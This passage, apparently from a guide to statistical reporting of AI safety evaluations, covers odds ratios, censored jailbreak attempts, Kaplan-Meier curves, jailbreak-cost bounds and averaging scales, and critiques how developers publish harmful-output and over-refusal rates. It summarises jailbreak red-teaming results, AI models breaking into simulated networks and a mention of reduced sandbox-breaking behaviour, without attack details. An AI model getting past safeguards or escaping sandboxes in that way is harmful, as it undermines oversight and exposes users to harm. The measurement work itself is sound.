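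The assumption of a single odds ratio can fail, as it does for A and B. B's odds of scoring at least 20 are 2.25 times A's, but A scores 50 on 10% of prompts and B never does. Testers should therefore compute the odds ratio at each grade before they fit the model, and report the share of responses at or above each grade when the ratios differ.

A single cut-off hides the same problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* notes that some judges produce a score between 0 and 1, which testers then turn into yes or no. With a cut-off of 0.1, the attack success rate is 10% for A and 20% for B, but with a cut-off of 0.5, it is 10% for A and 0% for B.

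Industry is also starting to use ordinal grades. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft system for rating jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The system grades capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3, then adds the grades into a rating from low to critical. Adding them treats a step in ease of discovery as equal to a step in capability gain, though the draft partly offsets this by letting capability gain set a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The baseline also moves as models improve, so a 0 in 2026 would mean something different from a 0 in 2028. An ordinal model can compare jailbreaks from one period, but a trend over several years would mix changes in the jailbreaks with changes in the scale.

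### Prompts that outlast the budget

A tester who stops after 100 failed attempts on a prompt knows only that breaking it takes more than 100. Statisticians call such a value censored. Dropping censored prompts removes the ones that were hardest to break.

Suppose testers break ten prompts on an old model, after 2, 4, 9, 14, 20, 20, 30, 45, 60 and 90 attempts. On a new model, they break five of ten, after 3, 5, 8, 12 and 40 attempts. Three more survive all 100 attempts, and a technical fault ends testing on the other two after 20. Among broken prompts, the median is 20 attempts for the old model and 8 for the new one, so the new model looks easier to break, even though testers did not break half of its prompts.

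The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share of prompts still unbroken after $t$ attempts without dropping any. At each attempt where a prompt breaks, it divides the number that break, $d_j$, by the number still under test, $n_j$:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{j:\,t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

| Attempt | Prompts still under test | Prompts that break | Estimated share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
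| 3 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 40 | 4 | 1 | 45% |

The calculation includes the two interrupted prompts up to attempt 20 and excludes them afterward. The curve first falls to half or below at attempt 40, so the median is 40, twice the old model's. If every prompt has the same maximum number of attempts, the curve equals one minus ASR@N.

The area under the curve up to 100 attempts is the average number of attempts per prompt for an attacker who stops at the first success or after 100 attempts. It is 54 for the new model and 29 for the old one. A report has to state the cut-off, because the average can grow without limit as the cut-off rises. In the $\text{Beta}(0.4,\,4)$ example, the average is 40 attempts with a cut-off of 100 and 172 with a cut-off of 1,000. With no cut-off it is infinite, because some prompts almost never break. Among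 the prompts in this example that break within 100 attempts, the average is 18.

Kaplan-Meier assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close a prompt is to breaking. Random technical faults satisfy this assumption, but if a tester abandons the prompts that look hopeless, the curve falls too fast and the model looks weaker than it is. When the outcome is money spent and the budget is a time limit, runs that spend faster are cut off at higher costs, so Kaplan-Meier can be biased even when every run has the same time limit.

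AISI's tests of AI systems as attackers have the same structure, but they measure how long a model takes to break into a simulated company network instead of how long people take to break the model. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts at one 32-step simulation. A median time based on those two would describe only the successful attempts, while the median over all ten exceeds the budget.

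In December 2026 AISI published results for a harder network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore covers all its runs, but the median for GPT-6 Astra could be too low if long runs were the most likely to go unfinished. GPT-5.6 Sol has no median, but it would appear on a survival curve as a flat line at 100%.

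### A cost with no successes

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a release from an AI security nonprofit, reports the cost of finding universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so the release puts their cost above $14,200.

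FAR.AI was right to report a lower limit for those two models, because leaving them out would have removed the most robust half of the comparison. But spending $14,200 without success doesn't show that the average cost is higher than that, just as 400 clean prompts don't show that a failure rate is below 1 in 400. If every dollar had the same chance of success, the 95% lower limit on the average cost would be about a third of the spending, or $4,740. That is still 82 times the cost for Grok and 17 times the cost for Gemini, so the ranking holds, but the "hundredfold" gap is less certain.

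The assumption that each attempt has the same chance of success is also doubtful. On Grok, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 expert-guided ones, so the cost of finding one depends heavily on who is searching. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques, while AISI's experts also develop new ones. By December 2025, AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

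## What is lost when results appear only on a transformed scale

FAR.AI published the dollar amounts behind its "hundredfold" gap in jailbreak costs, so readers can check the claim. Many safety results appear only as an odds ratio, a percentage change from the previous model, an average log-odds score or a grade, without the underlying figures.

Information about the original rates is lost when an analyst subtracts, averages or rescales transformed values and publishes only the result. Transforming a single rate loses nothing, because readers can convert it back. For example, log-odds of −3.48 correspond to a rate of 3.0%.

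### The missing starting rate

Subtracting one log-odds from another gives the logarithm of an odds ratio, and many pairs of rates share the same odds ratio. If model B's rate is $p_B$ and the odds ratio is $OR$, model A's rate is

$$p_A = \frac{OR \cdot p_B}{1-p_B+OR \cdot p_B}$$

The odds ratio between the two invented models was 3.06. Its practical meaning depends on where B starts:

| B's rate | A's rate | Extra harmful outputs per million requests | Rate ratio |
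|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 206 | 3.06 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 20,000 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 25.4% | 154,000 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 75.4% | 254,000 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 96.5% | 65,000 | 1.07 |

Publishing B's rate along with the odds ratio is enough to pick out the right row.

Indexes of ability have the same problem. In November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that five more points on Anthropic's capability index roughly double the chance of success at a task. A chance of 60% can't double, so the rule presumably refers to the odds. Doubling the odds raises a 1% chance to 2%, a 50% chance to 67% and a 90% chance to 95%. Readers can't work out from an index score alone which of these applies to the task they care about.

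Percentage changes also need a starting rate. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The overview doesn't give either count. If Sol had 500 flags and Astra 250, the evidence of improvement would be overwhelming. If Sol had 10 and Astra 5, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

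Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety filters blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two fields account for all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity, since $0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 40 = 55$. But these percentages don't determine the share of all requests blocked, which could have fallen from 2% to 0.9%, a drop of 11,000 blocks per million requests, or from 0.02% to 0.009%, a drop of 110 per million.

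The same article gives both rates for one result. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. The difference can look larger or smaller depending on the measure. It is a gap of 8.3 percentage points, a 10% increase in successes, a 44% reduction in misses, or an odds ratio of 2.0. Readers can calculate all four measures from the two rates, but they can't recover the rates from any one measure.

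### Averages that hide the worst category

Suppose a test covers three categories of harmful request, equally common in use. Model C has harmful-output rates of 0.1%, 0.1% and 10%. Model D has 1% in every category.

| Scale used for averaging | Model C | Model D | Safer model on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rates | 3.40% | 1.00% | D |
| Arcsine, converted back | 1.64% | 1.00% | D |
| Log-odds, converted back | 0.48% | 1.00% | C |
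| Log rate, converted back | 0.46% | 1.00% | C |

On a million requests, C would give about 34,000 harmful responses and D about 10,000. C still ranks as safer on the log scales because a tenfold reduction counts the same whatever the starting rate, and C's harmful-response rate is ten times lower than D's in two categories and ten times higher in one.

A developer who optimizes such a score has an incentive to make the wrong improvements. Cutting C's two low rates from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the average log rate from the equivalent of 0.46% to 0.10%, but lowers the true average only from 3.40% to 3.34%. Halving the 10% rate lowers the true average to 1.73%, but lowers the average log rate only to the equivalent of 0.37%.

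The choice of scale for averaging matters less when rates are moderate. In the HiBayES example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The midpoint of these scores is 65.5% on the plain scale and about 68% on the log-odds scale. For harmful-output rates of 0.1% and 10%, the plain midpoint is 5.05% and the log-odds midpoint is 1.04%, so averaging on the log-odds scale can understate the average harmful-output rate about fivefold.

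A weighted score of the log rates may be useful if each category has its own acceptable limit and a tenfold improvement is equally valuable in every category. The report should then state these conditions and list the category rates, or readers will mistake the score for an average amount of harm.

### The typical prompt and the average rate

In a mixed logistic model, the mean log-odds gives only the middle prompt's rate, and the average rate can be several times higher.

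Suppose the mean log-odds are −5. The middle prompt then has a harmful-output probability of 0.67%, however much the other prompts vary. The average rate depends heavily on the variation:

| Standard deviation of prompt effects | Middle prompt | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 1.5 | 0.67% | 1.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.67% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 0.67% | 5.2% |

The asymmetry arises because probabilities cannot fall below zero. With a standard deviation of 2, a prompt two standard deviations below the middle has a probability of 0.01%, only 0.66 percentage points lower than the middle. A prompt two standard deviations above it has a probability of 27%, which is 26 points higher. About 7% of prompts have a probability above 12%, and they produce more than half of all harmful outputs.

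A paper that publishes only the mean log-odds would give the same number for every row of the table. Converting that mean to a probability gives 0.67%, which fairly describes the result for a typical harmful request but equals the overall harmful-output rate only in the first row. Estimating how much harmful text a model will produce requires the average probability across requests.

### Interactions that appear and disappear

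Whether there is an interaction (an effect that differs between groups) can depend on the scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 provides a real case. The company tested its models on harmful requests with and without the system prompt of its chat app, the standing instructions that the app gives the model before each conversation. Anthropic publishes the share of harmless responses. Subtracting those shares from 100% gives the harmful-output rates:

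| Model | Without system prompt | With system prompt | Reduction in points | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 4.86 | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 2.20 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 2.53 | 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 2.60 | 6.7 |

The system prompt reduced the rates of Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 by almost the same number of percentage points. The two reductions differ by 0.07 points, which is well within the margins of error that Anthropic gives. On a log scale, the system prompt helped Fable 5 much more, cutting its rate by a factor of 6.7, compared with 4.2 for Sonnet 5. If the published margins are 95% intervals and the errors in the four rates are independent, the difference on the log scale is more than twice its margin of error.

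So a paper could truthfully report a significant interaction from these four numbers if it analysed them on the log-odds scale, and none if it analysed the rates.

Changing the scale can also reverse which group shows the larger effect. Suppose a safeguard lowers the harmful-output rate from 40% to 30% in one language and from 2% to 0.5% in another. In percentage points, the reduction is almost seven times as large in the first language. On the log-odds scale, it is larger in the second, where the odds fall by a factor of 4.1 rather than 1.6. Only an interaction in which one group gets better and the other gets worse appears on every scale, because no rescaling that keeps rates in order can turn a rise into a fall.

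A logistic regression with no interaction term can also hide a difference that matters. The earlier safeguard that halves the odds everywhere requires no interaction term, yet it prevents about 30 times as many harmful outputs per request at a starting rate of 40% as at 1%. A team that took the lack of an interaction to mean equal benefit would put the safeguard in the wrong place. The number of harmful outputs prevented is usually the right basis for deciding where to deploy a safeguard, so the analyst should test whether the absolute reduction in the harmful-output rate varies between settings. The log scale suits questions about mechanism, such as whether a filter catches the same share of harmful responses in every language.

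### Odds ratios that change without confounding

Analysts often add a variable such as the category of request to a regression, and if the estimated effect changes, they suspect confounding, meaning that one model got a harder mix of prompts than the other. Odds ratios can change even when both models answered exactly the same prompts. Take a prompt set that is half fraud requests and half requests for insults:

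| Prompts | Model E harmful | Model F harmful | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9.0 |
| Insults | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9.0 |
| All | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 in each half and 5.4 overall. A regression with a term for the category would give 9, and one without it would give 5.4. Both are correct, because the 9 compares the models within a category and the 5.4 compares their overall rates. Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible. The percentage-point difference and the rate ratio are collapsible. The overall difference is the average of the differences within the categories, and the overall rate ratio of 2.3 is the average of 5 and 1.8 weighted by model E's rates.

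The overall odds ratio is close to the odds ratio within each category when every rate is low. If B's rates are 1% and 3% in two equally large categories and the odds ratio is 3.06 in both, the overall odds ratio is 3.03. But the gap can be larger when the average rate is low and some prompts still have high probabilities. In the mixed model with a mean log-odds of −5 and a standard deviation of 2, a safeguard that lowers every prompt's log-odds by 1 has an odds ratio of 0.37 on each prompt, but the average rate falls from 3.2% to 1.4%, an odds ratio of 0.43. For the same reason, the odds ratio between models A and B is 5 on the same prompt but 3.06 between their overall rates.

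Comparing odds ratios across papers is risky. Two teams could test the same safeguard on equally difficult prompts and get different odds ratios because only one included prompt effects in its statistical model, or because one prompt set varied more than the other.

### What percentage points hide

Percentage-point differences can also hide how much a safeguard matters. A safeguard that cuts the harmful-output rate from 2% to 0.2% and one that cuts it from 40% to 38.2% both reduce it by 1.8 points. With the first, someone sending new harmful requests would need 500 on average, instead of 50, to get one harmful answer. The second barely changes the number needed.

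Al Hasan and Biswas's figures for Llama-3.1-8B show why both ratios and percentage-point differences are necessary. The model complied with 0.20% of toxic prompts about women and 0.04% of those about Muslims. It wrongly refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people. The gap in harmful compliance is fivefold, while the gap in over-refusal is only 1.4-fold. In percentage points, the over-refusal gap is 30 times as large (4.80 against 0.16). A reader who sees only ratios would focus on the toxic prompts, which is the wrong priority if the concern is how many users are affected. With only percentage-point differences, the reader would miss how uneven the protection against toxic prompts is.

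Ratios can also carry over better from one prompt set to another. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI adapted a jailbreak test by removing the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This is a sensible way to spread out scores that are close to perfect, but it raises every failure rate. If the same filtering left 80 of the 400 prompts in the running example, A's rate would rise from 3% to 15% and B's from 1% to 5%. The difference would grow from 2 percentage points to 10, while the rate ratio would stay at 3.0 and the odds ratio would rise to 3.35. An absolute rate from a filtered set is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use.

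Forecasting errors for rare events are also easier to judge as ratios, which is one reason Jones and colleagues report theirs on a logarithmic scale. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast its rate of disallowed content by having it write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations. To check the method, OpenAI ran the same simulation for the older GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's actual rates. The typical error was a factor of 1.2. For content that appears in 0.05% of replies, that is an error of only 0.01 percentage points.

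Finally, models on the log-odds scale often fit better and, if their assumptions hold, give narrower intervals. This is a good reason to fit on that scale, but not to publish results on it. NIST recommends such models and shows its own results as accuracies with intervals. Luettgau and colleagues also fit on log-odds and report probabilities, for instance 84% with an interval from 83% to 85% for the reasoning questions.

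### Getting the rates back

Each AI model's average predicted rate and the difference between those averages restore the information lost on the transformed scale. Researchers can calculate both from any logistic or mixed model.

1. Fit the model on the log-odds scale.
2. For every prompt, predict the probability of a harmful output under the first model, then under the second, leaving the prompt's category and other characteristics unchanged.
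3. Average the probabilities for each model, weighting the categories by how common or how important they are.
4. Subtract one average from the other for the difference, or divide for the rate ratio.

The order of conversion and averaging matters. Converting each prediction to a probability and then averaging gives model C in the three-category example its true 3.4%, while averaging the log-odds and then converting gives 0.48%.

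Step 2 must change if the claim is about a population of prompts. The analyst draws many new prompt effects from the fitted distribution, for example 100,000 values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and averages the resulting probabilities. Using the estimated effects of the tested prompts would support a claim about those prompts only.

There are several ways to convert an interval back to the probability scale. The delta method does it by multiplying the standard error of the log-odds by $p(1-p)$. For model A this gives the textbook standard error of 0.85 points, so the resulting interval has the same faults near zero as the textbook interval.

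Simulation avoids that. The analyst draws perhaps 10,000 sets of coefficients from a normal distribution with the variances and covariances reported by the software, repeats steps 2 to 4 for each set, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results. A Bayesian fit already provides such draws. A bootstrap that resamples whole templates and refits the model each time also gives an interval, with fewer assumptions, provided there are enough templates.

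Whichever method the analyst uses, the draws must include the standard deviation of the prompt effects. In the table of average rates, increasing that standard deviation from 1.5 to 2.5 raised the average from 1.8% to 5.2%, so an interval that treats the estimated value as exact would be far too narrow.

Converting the limits for each model separately and subtracting them is also a mistake. Subtracting opposite ends of the Wilson intervals for models A and B gives −0.8 to 4.8 points, compared with 0.4 to 4.1 for the proper paired interval. If one model has no failures, these methods do not work and the analyst has to use the rule of three instead.

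### What developers publish

Companies report results in different ways, even within a single document. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives absolute rates for each model, usually with a margin of error, which is better than most companies' reporting. For conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, it reports appropriate responses in 60% (± 14%) of cases for Fable 5.1 and 54% (± 14%) for Mythos 5. The margins let a reader see that the six-point gain may be noise.

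The wording used to report these rates is less neutral than the numbers. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate (94.67%) as almost two percentage points below that of Opus 5 (96.34%). It is equally correct to say that the share of harmful responses rose by 46%, from 3.66% to 5.33%. Anthropic adds that its grading is deliberately strict and that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use while giving too much practical detail, which affects how serious the 1.67-point increase is.

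A margin of error also allows a rough guess at the number of prompts, which the tables omit. If the margins are standard 95% intervals, the 94.67% (± 0.73%) is as precise as a rate from about 3,600 independent responses, and the 96.34% (± 0.16%) is as precise as one from about 53,000. The over-refusal rate of 0% has no margin. Its upper bound would be 0.08% with 3,600 prompts, or 0.008% with the roughly 36,000 that the margin on the chat app's over-refusal rate implies.

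The main safety table in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives absolute scores without intervals or counts. On prompts about gore, the share of acceptable responses was 0.800 for GPT-5.5, 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.600 for Terra and 0.585 for Luna. These scores, and those of the three older models in the same row, are all multiples of 1/65 after rounding, so a test of 65 prompts, or a multiple of 65, would fit. With 65 prompts, GPT-5.5 would have given 52 acceptable responses and Sol 46, a difference of 9 points with an unpaired interval from about −5 to 24. The 21.5-point drop from GPT-5.5 to Luna would be clearly significant. OpenAI singles out gore as the exception to otherwise similar performance, and the inferred counts support that for Luna and Terra but not clearly for Sol.

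The forecasts in the same card are a better example. OpenAI reports that disallowed sexual content "increased by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%". The relative change shows that the model's behaviour shifted, and the rates show that this amounts to about 200 more replies per million. Giving both also helps with rounding, because the increase could be anything from 18% to 67% based on the rounded rates alone. OpenAI tested these changes at the 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the flagged changes may be false alarms. A change of this size needs at least 80,000 or so replies per model to pass such a test, so the simulation was probably large.

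Some summaries contain no numbers. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's overview of its November 2026 models, in which OpenAI reports performance similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests and mentions "regressions in jailbreak resistance". A reader can't tell whether resistance fell from 99.9% to 99.5% or from 95% to 80%.

Google has often reported safety results as changes from an earlier model. Its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Flash reported that the model did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on a test of text responses, but gave neither model's rate. If the figure is in percentage points, the violation rate could have risen from 1% to 5.1% or from 30% to 34.1%. If it is a relative change, the rate could have risen from 1% to only 1.04%. It is also hard to track results across several cards, because each card uses a different predecessor and the tests change in between.

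Grades remove even more information. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts systems into five grades. In version 1.0, released in December 2024, a system earned the top grade, Excellent, if it gave violating responses to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. The other four grades were relative to the violation rate of a reference system built from openly available models. Very Good meant less than half the reference rate, Good meant between half and one and a half times that rate, Fair meant up to three times, and Poor meant more than three times.

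If the reference system has a rate of 4%, a model at 2.1% and a model at 5.9% are both graded Good, although the second produces almost three times as many violations. If the next version uses a reference system with a rate of 1%, the model at 2.1% becomes Fair without having changed. A model near a boundary can also change grade by chance. With 20 violations on 1,000 prompts, its rate is 2.0% and its Wilson interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, which covers both Very Good and Good against the 4% reference. Grades are easy for buyers to understand, and a relative standard can tighten as the field improves. Both advantages remain if the benchmark publishes the rate, the interval and the reference system's rate next to the grade.

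### What a results table should contain

In medicine, CONSORT, the guideline that many journals require for reports of randomized trials, recommends giving both the absolute and the relative effect for any yes/no outcome. A drug that halves the risk of stroke may prevent a stroke in one of every ten patients or in one of every ten thousand, and a patient deciding whether to accept its side effects needs to know which.

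The short table below applies the same recommendation to a comparison of two language models, A and B, which each answered the same 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts once. The intervals in the last column are paired.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 12 of 400 | 4 of 400 | 10 only A, 2 only B, 2 both |
| Harmful-output rate (95% interval) | 3.0% (1.7% to 5.2%) | 1.0% (0.4% to 2.5%) | +2.0 points (0.4 to 4.1) |
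| Ratio of harmful-output rates | | | 3.0 (1.1 to 8.0) |
| Harmless prompts refused | 20 of 400 | 36 of 400 | 8 only A, 24 only B, 12 both |
| Over-refusal rate (95% interval) | 5.0% (3.3% to 7.6%) | 9.0% (6.6% to 12.2%) | −4.0 points (−7.0 to −1.3) |
| Ratio of over-refusal rates | | | 0.56 (0.37 to 0.84) |

A note under the table should state how the testers chose the prompts, whether any prompts share a template, which judge labelled the responses, what the judge's error rates were, and how the testers counted blocked or unfinished responses. The note can also include an odds ratio from a regression, with a list of the variables used.
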